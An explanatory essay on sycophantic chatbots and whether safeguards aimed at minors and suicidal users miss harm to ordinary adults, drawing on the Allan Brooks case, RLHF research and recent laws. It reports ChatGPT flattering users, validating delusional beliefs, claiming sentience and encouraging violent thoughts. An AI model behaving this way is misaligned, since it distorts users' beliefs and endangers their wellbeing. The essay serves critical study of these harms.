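# Whether safeguards aimed at vulnerable chatbot users miss harm to ordinary people

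## Targeted safeguards, universal safeguards and the harms at issue

As reports of psychological harm from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have accumulated, companies and lawmakers have added safeguards. Many of these are targeted, meaning they apply only once a user is known to be in crisis or to belong to an at-risk group, such as minors. Universal safeguards apply to every user by default. How much weight to put on each kind depends on whether chatbots also harm people whom nobody would have identified as at risk in advance.

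### The Brooks case

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter and separated father of three who lives east of Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Within 36 messages ChatGPT had gone from explaining geometry to congratulating Brooks on having "pierced the veil". Over the next days the conversation produced a theory in which numbers change over time, and then a claim that the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On 15 May Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian federal police to warn them. He came to spend more than ten hours a day on the chatbot, barely eating and sleeping badly. He repeatedly asked whether he was delusional, and the first time ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

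The episode ended on 24 May, when Brooks described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini as a neutral hypothetical and it gave a probability close to zero that the theory was true. He had asked a more leading question earlier and been told that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. By then his exchange with ChatGPT had lasted some 300 hours and run to more than a million words, Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Brooks recalls in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and went into therapy.

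"I have no preexisting mental health conditions," Brooks told CNN's reporter Gold in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. This is his own account, and although reporters could check the transcript, it can't establish his psychiatric history. Brooks is also suing OpenAI, which asks the public in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgment on the mental-health lawsuits against it until the courts have established the facts.

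OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published three months later, lists what triggered the safeguards of the time. Suicidal intent brought a referral to a crisis line, a plan to harm others sent the conversation to human reviewers, and users whom the company knew to be under 18 got stricter protections. None of these seems to have applied to Brooks while he held the belief. He was an adult who threatened nobody, and by his account the suicidal thoughts came after the belief had collapsed. The document acknowledges that the early measures "prioritized acute self-harm". Its example of what they could miss is much closer to Brooks's case than any of the listed triggers. In it, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and announces a plan to drive around the clock.

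Once the episode was under way, though, Brooks showed signs of trouble. He typed "I have lost my mind" into the chat and reported that his brother suspected mania. The signs were even clearer in ChatGPT's messages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran classifiers (programs that sort messages by type) over a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they found ChatGPT agreeing unwaveringly in 86 per cent of its messages and flattering Brooks as unique in 91 per cent. OpenAI had built these classifiers in research with MIT earlier that year, as the news site Futurism noted. Nolan quotes Adler's complaint that their signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The two percentages come from one conversation and do not show how far it departed from normal ones. But this kind of check is a universal safeguard, because it examines the chatbot's messages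 and requires no information about the user.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Adler's classifiers were detecting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the context does not warrant it, because agreeing with a true claim is correct.

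Much of the tendency seems to come from training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the usual version, the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Finally, developers push the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal solution to that trade-off:

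$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $\beta$ measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the belief. When $\beta$ is small, this condition reduces to whether the agreeing answers have a higher average score.

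An invented example gives a sense of the size. Say raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5, and say the original model agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the trained model agrees 54% of the time. A mild lean among raters has become the chatbot's majority behaviour. (A model that almost never agreed with the claim to begin with would hardly move, because there would be little agreement to amplify.)

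It is now less clear how strongly raters favour validation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic and that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined three large sets of human comparisons and found that ties were the most common outcome. Preferred answers were more validating more often than they were less validating, but the margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate where the margin was large. On false claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for the Community Alignment dataset leaned slightly against it.

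People's liking for flattery does not fully explain why models flatter, but this does not refute the amplification result. The condition in Shapira and colleagues concerns prompts that carry a false belief, not the average prompt, and score gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of pressure to agree. When an AI judge graded a small model by rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness, unwarranted agreement was about 3 points higher than under rubrics that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models. The profile effect may be relevant to Brooks, since OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats in April 2025. That month, OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update that, as its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits, relied too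 much on short-term user feedback.

These pressures don't depend on the user being vulnerable, so chatbot users in general are exposed to sycophancy, even if serious harm from it turns out to be less widespread.

### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is broader and combines delusions with hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and trouble functioning. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) give both definitions and use the term "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

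"AI psychosis", the usual phrase in the press, is imprecise. It is not a diagnosis, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that reports mention hallucinations and thought disorder, which are also symptoms of psychosis, far less often than delusions. The phrase also suggests that the AI was the cause. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads a person to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. A more careful term is AI-associated delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. They can develop through a delusional spiral, in which the user and chatbot repeatedly reinforce each other's false claims and the user becomes more confident in them.

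Moore and colleagues studied such spirals in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. They excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the figure does not show whether sycophancy is rarer in conversations that end well.

Even the careful term fits Brooks imperfectly, because a clinician could reasonably hesitate to call his belief "fixed". He held it despite his brother's objections and the silence of nearly every expert he contacted, which sounds like a delusion. But he doubted it throughout, and he gave it up the same day a second chatbot plainly contradicted it.

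### Two kinds of harm

Delusion, hospitalization and suicide are severe harms, but they are rare among chatbot users as a whole. Other harms are mild but may be very common, such as becoming more confident in a weak opinion, depending on the chatbot for decisions, or never making up after a quarrel because the chatbot took the user's side. These hardly count as injuries to one person, but they might add up to a large harm across hundreds of millions of people.

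Writers often offer evidence about one kind of harm as evidence about the other. Olisaeloka and colleagues, for instance, suggest that continued use in a vulnerable state breeds isolation and misplaced trust, which further entrench delusional thinking. For this, they cite a 2026 paper in *Science* on how sycophantic AI affects dependence and people's willingness to repair relationships, which is relevant to trust but does not measure delusion. The opposite inference is no safer, because one man's hospitalization after weeks of conversation is little evidence of how a typical week of use affects an average user.

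Both harms could still come from one process at different doses. If so, findings about mild effects would partly apply to severe ones, but anyone relying on that link has to demonstrate it first.

The best-known statistic in this area comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports both figures. NPR calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be about 560,000 people. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychotic or manic symptoms, whatever software they use. The estimate indicates how many people with such symptoms are talking to ChatGPT, but not how many of them the chatbot made worse.

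### What "ordinary" means

News stories about people like Brooks tend to stress that they were ordinary, a word with at least these meanings:

1. The person has no psychiatric diagnosis.
2. The person has no risk marker at all, a risk marker being any trait or circumstance that goes with higher risk, such as past psychosis, sleep loss or bereavement.
3. No policy would have flagged the person beforehand.

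Brooks said he had no diagnosis, and no policy flagged him. It is much less clear that he had no risk markers. He had used ChatGPT to work through his feelings after his marriage ended in 2022, and during the episode he slept little and smoked cannabis compulsively. According to Milton, however, both came after he had become absorbed in the conversation, and the chatbot guided him through cannabis-assisted meditation. The sleep loss and smoking therefore look at least partly like effects of the spiral.

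A policy aimed at minors or suicidal users would have missed two other people, though both had risk markers. James, a married technology worker whom Gold interviewed, spent nine weeks convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. He has no history of psychosis but takes a low dose of an antidepressant. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, also with no history of psychotic illness, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

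From here on, "ordinary user" means someone whom no targeted safeguard would flag beforehand, and "vulnerable user" means someone whom a given policy identifies as being at higher risk. Policies use different criteria, so "vulnerable" means little until the criterion is stated. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) refers to safeguards "to protect vulnerable users", which could mean a few per cent of users or nearly all of them.

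### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Public health has terms for the choice between targeted and universal safeguards. In 1983 the American physician Robert Gordon proposed classifying preventive measures by who receives them. Universal prevention goes to everybody. Selective prevention goes to members of a group whose average risk is higher, whether or not they show signs of trouble themselves. Indicated prevention goes to individuals who already show such signs.

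OpenAI added an example of each to ChatGPT in the months after Brooks's spiral. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced break reminders on 4 August. These are universal because they depend on the length of the session, not on who the user is. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* previewed parental controls, which are selective. It also promised to route sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before they answer, which is an indicated measure. Here, "targeted safeguards" covers both selective and indicated ones.

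Selective and indicated measures miss people for different reasons. A selective measure would never have reached Brooks, whatever he typed, unless its target group had included him. An indicated measure might have reached him on the day he wrote that he had lost his mind, but by then the belief had a strong hold on him. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, and spirals happen in long conversations.

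There are three main positions on where protection should go. Some argue for protecting identified groups first, because severe harm falls mostly on people with recognizable risk markers and safeguards do the most good there. Others argue that a validating chatbot can mislead anyone, because steady agreement affects normal reasoning even in people with no illness. A third view treats vulnerability as a temporary state. A sleepless week or a bereavement can bring it on, and it may be gone a month later, so any fixed list of vulnerable people will be wrong much of the time.

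## Whom present laws and company safeguards protect

As of December 2026, most chatbot safeguards apply only to users who are under 18 or who have expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Other adults get little more than an occasional reminder that the chatbot is not human.

In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI and New York and California as leading the way. Each state passed its first chatbot law in 2025, which included some duties toward every user, and a much stricter law for minors in 2026. The table compares these four laws with European and Chinese rules and some company measures. An "operator" is whoever makes the chatbot available.

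| Measure | Status | Trigger | What an adult who triggers nothing receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | None for notices; suicidal or self-harm expressions for a crisis referral | A notice, at the start and every three hours, that the chatbot is not human |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Suicidal or self-harm expressions; being a known minor | A notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could take it for a human |
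| New York, Article 48 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Being under 18, or of unchecked age | Nothing, once the operator has checked the user's age |
| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Being under 18 | Nothing, unless the operator extends the child protections to everyone |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force since February 2025 | Manipulation that does significant harm | The ban itself, which covers any person |
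| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force since February 2025 | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation | Nothing |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Use of a service that offers sustained emotional interaction; extra rules for minors | The provider's general design duties |
| OpenAI, crisis referral and human review | Described in August 2025 | Suicidal intent; a plan to harm others | Nothing |
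| OpenAI, parental controls and age prediction | Added after August 2025 | Being a minor, or seeming to be one | Nothing |
| OpenAI, break reminders | Announced in August 2025 | A long session | A suggestion to take a break |
| Character.AI, end of open-ended roleplay | Announced in 2025 | Being under 18 | Nothing |

### Notices for every user

Among the state laws, New York's Article 47 comes closest to a universal safeguard. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires the operator of an "AI companion" to tell each user at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), and again at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator who doesn't comply.

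The notice corrects only the mistake of taking the software for a person. James, who believed that ChatGPT was sentient, could have accepted every notice and kept his belief, since a sentient program would not be human either. Brooks's error was about mathematics. Using the chatbot ten hours a day, he would have seen about four notices a day, none of them relevant to whether his theory could break encryption.

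It is also unclear whether Article 47 covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. To count as an AI companion, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could plausibly argue that its assistant is exempt, even if some customers use it as a confidant.

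California's first law has a broader definition but requires less of operators. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that serve only a narrow purpose, such as customer service, so it probably covers ChatGPT. But the operator must tell an adult that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, and most people who open ChatGPT know it isn't. The law also requires a reminder every three hours that mentions taking a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. The only disclosure every adult must receive is that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

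SB 243 gives adults a right to sue, which Article 47 does not. Anyone injured by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the operator must have breached one of the duties in the law, and an adult whom a chatbot has flattered into a false belief would struggle to find one that it had breached.

### Suicidal thoughts as a trigger

Both of the 2025 laws also require operators to maintain a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users who express them to a crisis service. These measures cover every user but take effect only after someone types a message that the system recognizes, which makes them indicated prevention in Gordon's terms.

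A safeguard triggered by suicidal messages is a poor fit for delusions. In the logs of 19 users that Moore and colleagues collected, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Out of 391,562 messages by users and chatbots together, the researchers validated 69 in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. That is probably an undercount, because they set a strict threshold for labels about harm and chose the logs for their delusional content. Even so, the safeguard would not activate in nearly all of these conversations. It still matters a great deal when it does, since one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

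The two 2025 state laws also don't require a protocol for violence toward others, although OpenAI's human review is meant to cover it. Moore and colleagues found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

Public reporting will have the same emphasis. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. Neither state requires operators to report how many adults appear to be losing touch with reality.

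### Limits on flattery for minors

The two 2026 laws go much further and regulate the chatbot's own behaviour. California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, notes that even OpenAI supported the law. The state senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

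The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), reads in places like a description of a delusional spiral. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child through a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
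- discouraging breaks
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

By default, operators must also switch off memory of past conversations and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

These rules limit the conditions in which spirals develop. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and Brooks spent about five times as long on ChatGPT each day as the law would allow a child. The memory rule also matters because a stored profile of the user can make a chatbot more likely to agree without good reason. But these limits all stop applying when the user turns 18, and no evidence so far suggests that flattering chatbots stop affecting people at that age.

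New York's Article 48 uses the same age cutoff but blunter wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". Others are personal opinions, emotional appeals, encouragement to keep secrets or self-isolate, and the use of health or personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers nearly any conversational system built on generative AI. It exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, which closes the gap Article 47 leaves for general assistants. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

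How well this will work depends partly on how "sycophancy" is interpreted, because the law does not define it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit focused on data protection, told Levy that the broad wording leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's version is easier to apply, at least in principle, because praise counts only if it is disproportionate to the context, which is close to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test for sycophancy.

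Protection for minors is also less complete than the headlines suggest. The statute lets an operator who finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, although Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents. Legislators also dropped a duty in an earlier version, summarized by CalMatters (2026), that would have required operators to ensure their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor.

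SB 1119 may temporarily weaken protection for minors in California. It deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users known to be minors, including the requirement to remind them every three hours to take a break. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws, the state will not require these reminders until the new duties begin on 1 July.

### Users of unknown age

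Both of the 2026 laws contain a route to universal protection, which news coverage has mostly passed over.

New York's ban lets an operator provide the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine this. The ban therefore fully protects anyone whose age the operator has not checked, including adults. Users cannot lift it by saying they are adults, because operators may rely on a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor.

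California lets operators either determine each user's age, mainly from an age signal that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or apply the child protections to all users. Operators that choose the second option can relax the default limits on time, memory and notifications only for users they actually know are not children.

I would be surprising if many large companies chose this route.

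Adults in California would face a two-hour daily limit until they proved their age, and a chatbot in New York could not offer an opinion or recall yesterday's conversation about a bad back. Companies can avoid imposing these restrictions on most customers by checking ages, so both laws will probably lead to more age checks and little change for adults. A 16-year-old whom the check mistakes for an adult loses all of the protections.

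### Company measures

Company safeguards cover much the same people as the laws do. OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction are meant for minors, while its crisis referrals and human review are triggered by what a user types. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced an end to open-ended roleplay for under-18s. That change left the feature in place for adults.

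OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations to slower, more careful models could in principle catch an adult who shows distress without mentioning suicide. But the system has to recognize the distress, and someone whose grandiose beliefs are escalating may seem delighted. Break reminders don't depend on detecting distress, but users can dismiss them. OpenAI applies both measures to adults voluntarily, so it could weaken them without breaking any of the four state laws.

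### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act covers both ordinary and vulnerable users. Article 5(1)(a) protects anyone, banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities stemming from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and a regulator applying it need not show that the system used a manipulative technique.

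On paper, all European adults have a protection much stronger than a notice. Its weak point is the word "purposefully", because a company could reply that sycophancy is a by-product of training and that nobody designed the chatbot to manipulate. The clause on vulnerabilities doesn't have this problem, but a sleepless or recently bereaved adult doesn't fit easily into any of its three categories.

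China's rules apply by type of service. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures cover public services that simulate human personality and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classes Article 10 as a design requirement on providers, so they must meet it whether or not a user shows signs of trouble.

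Minors get additional protection. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) lists bans on content that could encourage unsafe behaviour in minors or trigger extreme emotional responses in them. An adult who uses a companion app thus has some protection by default, but one who discusses number theory with a general assistant may have none, because the assistant is not obviously an emotional service.

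### The attorneys general's letter

The broadest official demand for universal safeguards came from American attorneys general. In August 2025, a coalition of 44 wrote to AI companies about children's safety (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). On 9 December, a coalition of 42 wrote to thirteen companies, objecting more generally to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). They asserted that such outputs had harmed children, the elderly and people with mental illness, as well as "people without prior vulnerabilities".

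The letter gives no source for that last claim, which is the one at issue here. The incidents it lists come mostly from news reports, which seldom establish a person's psychiatric history. The attorneys general also define "delusional" output broadly, as output that is false or likely to mislead, including output that makes the chatbot seem human, so an ordinary factual error would qualify. Although the letter clearly shows official concern, it is weak evidence about who is harmed.

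Its requests are nonetheless the most thorough set of protections for users in general that any public body in this account has proposed. Thirteen of the sixteen apply mainly regardless of who the user is. They include safety tests for sycophancy before release, a permanent on-screen warning, independent audits, recall of models whose dangerous outputs a company can't stop, and direct notice to users whom a chatbot has exposed to harmful outputs. Yet the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) presented the requests as safeguards to protect "vulnerable residents". The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026.

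The letter creates no new duties, but the attorneys general also pointed to existing laws that cover everyone, such as those against defective products and deceptive practices. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging, in Levy's summary, that it had hurt children and deceived adults. If the states prove that OpenAI deceived adults, these older general laws could help adults more than any of the new chatbot laws. That claim is still unproven, though, and lawsuits come after the harm has happened.

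### Vulnerable adults without protection

The claim that present rules protect vulnerable people and neglect ordinary ones is therefore only partly true. The four state laws protect children and people who mention suicide or self-harm, but none requires safeguards because a user has a psychiatric diagnosis, a past psychosis or a recent bereavement. An adult with schizophrenia who does not mention suicide or self-harm gets the same notices as an adult with no psychiatric history. The EU's reference to disability may be an exception, but it requires proof of exploitation and prescribes no particular safeguard.

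One practical reason is that an operator can request an age signal from a phone, whereas a system that asked users for their psychiatric history would be intrusive and easy to evade. Still, a policy of "protecting the vulnerable first" would have to be built almost from scratch for adults, so arguing for it is not simply a defence of current law.

If a 47-year-old New Yorker begins a conversation like Brooks's on 2 January 2027, Article 48 will forbid the chatbot to flatter her until the operator has verified that she is an adult. After that, the chatbot may tell her that she has discovered a hidden truth. If it counts as an AI companion, the operator must remind her every three hours that it is not human. If she types that she has lost her mind, neither New York law clearly obliges the operator to respond, because she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm.

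## The case for protecting identified groups first

If an adult with a history of psychosis gets no more protection than anyone else, an obvious reform is to protect such people first. Supporters can accept that chatbots flatter everybody, as long as the severe harm falls mainly on a recognizable minority. They add that other adults should not lose a useful or comforting tool for the minority's sake.

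### Predisposition and stress

In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued, according to PsyPost, that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a "cognitive dissonance" that could trigger psychosis in predisposed people. He had tried the chatbots himself, and he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that his gut feeling was that they "could be risky for people who are prone to developing delusions".

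Østergaard has since put more weight on sycophancy. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he describes how a person prone to psychosis mentions a slightly improbable idea, the chatbot confirms it, and repetition carries the person's thinking further from reality. He is "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role, but calls his opinion "quite uninteresting" until researchers have tested it. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several cases in which chatbot use seemed to have worsened an illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

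The theory behind this concern is the stress-vulnerability model, which the psychologists Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977 to explain schizophrenia. In it, a psychotic episode begins when stress exceeds what a person can cope with, and less stress is enough to trigger one in a more vulnerable person. Vulnerability can come from genes, brain development or early trauma. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat the chatbot as a new kind of stressor. Users can lose sleep because it is available all night, and it can take the place of friends who would have objected to a strange idea. Hudon and Stip make no causal claim, but they suggest testing whether exposure, such as hours of use per day or use at night, does more harm to people who already have risk markers such as past trauma or poor sleep.

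Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, told Gavin in *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often starts after someone with an underlying vulnerability goes through an event such as a breakup or trying a strong drug for the first time. He said a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be another trigger, although he had not yet treated a patient for whom this had happened. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor made a similar distinction in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that AI can "spark the downward spiral" but "does not make the biological conditions" for delusion.

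The same article describes how the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues analyzed 17 cases reported in the press. Morrin calls the chatbot's effect "a sort of echo chamber for one". His team found clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. That doesn't rule out a predisposition, because someone can be vulnerable for years without falling ill, and press reports are a poor source of evidence about it. Morrin criticizes the companies for not having involved people who have lived with severe mental illness, "whose voices are critical in this area".

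I think the model supports a weaker claim than its users sometimes want.

*Using Crisis Theory in Dealing With Severe Mental Illness* notes that Zubin and Spring defined vulnerability as the probability that a person will have a psychiatric episode. Everyone has some such probability, so there is no natural line between the vulnerable and the rest. An added stressor causes an episode when it exceeds the stress a person can still tolerate. Light chatbot use should do this only to a few people who were already close to an episode. Using a chatbot ten hours a day for three weeks, with little food or sleep, is a much bigger stressor and could cause episodes in people who started far from one. So the model predicts that harm is concentrated among the predisposed, but less so as use becomes more extreme.

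### Helping where the risk is highest

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) set out the general case for targeting, and most of the case against it, in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. He distinguishes a high-risk strategy for preventing disease, which finds and protects susceptible individuals, from a population strategy, which lowers everyone's exposure to the cause, often by a small amount.

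Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. It puts limited resources where the need is greatest. If a measure has the same side effects for everybody, the balance of benefit and harm is best for the people with most to gain. People also act on advice when they have a special reason to. In a trial among London civil servants, Rose and his colleagues screened some 20,000 men and picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk. They counselled a random half, with results that Rose called excellent, because the men knew why they in particular had to stop.

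Østergaard's advice to patients works in the same way. He thinks that people who know they are vulnerable, because of their own illness or a family history of severe mental illness, should be very careful with chatbots, and that psychiatric services should tell patients and relatives this. Clinics already have their patients' psychiatric histories, so companies don't have to ask customers for them. The advice also doesn't burden other users. But it misses people who have never seen a psychiatrist and know of no such illness in the family, and it may become harder to follow. Rose observed that people struggle to eat or drink differently from their friends, and a patient whose employer and classmates all use chatbots will have the same trouble.

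A policy based on risk would also differ considerably from the new state laws. *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability* puts the peak age of onset for psychotic disorders at 20.5, but the California and New York limits on flattery stop at 18. Gavin cites data from the research organization RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice, compared with 13% of everyone aged 12 to 21. A lawmaker who wanted to target psychosis would probably start by extending the protections for minors by several years.

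Safeguards could also target users by their behaviour, and Østergaard tried a crude version of this. He opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to have at least hypomania, a milder form of mania. ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He then told it that the exchange was meant to show the risk to people prone to mental disorder, and asked whether it could see the problem. It did, and listed the reinforcement of manic or grandiose thinking as the first danger. Østergaard wonders whether a chatbot could run such a check unprompted and adjust its tone for the person who needs it. His test was easy because he had just told the chatbot what was wrong, and he noticed that it flattered him even then. But a working version would not change other users' conversations.

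Østergaard wants targeted measures to protect predisposed people first. He also wants governments to require every chatbot to pass "psychological safety tests" before release, as a safeguard for all users.

### Treating adults as adults

The other half of the case concerns users outside the identified groups. Its best-known advocate is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In an August 2025 post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that most users can keep reality apart from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot". He did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in that group, and he also called user freedom a core principle.

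A month later, Altman (2025) explained the principle in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. OpenAI's internal phrase for it is "Treat our adult users like adults", which means giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. In Altman's view, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy, and he accepts that some adults may have to show identification as a result.

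In October Sam Altman applied this to mental health. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025). The company now had "new tools" and could relax the restrictions in most cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). After a backlash, he added that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025).

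Altman has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and Axios pointed out that the change could help sell subscriptions, but users do lose something they value. Roytburg (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly to the new model's colder manner that the company brought the old one back. Some people also care a lot about these conversations. Fortune (2025) cites a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure looks high to me, and a counselling company conducted the survey, but even a tenth of it would be millions of people.

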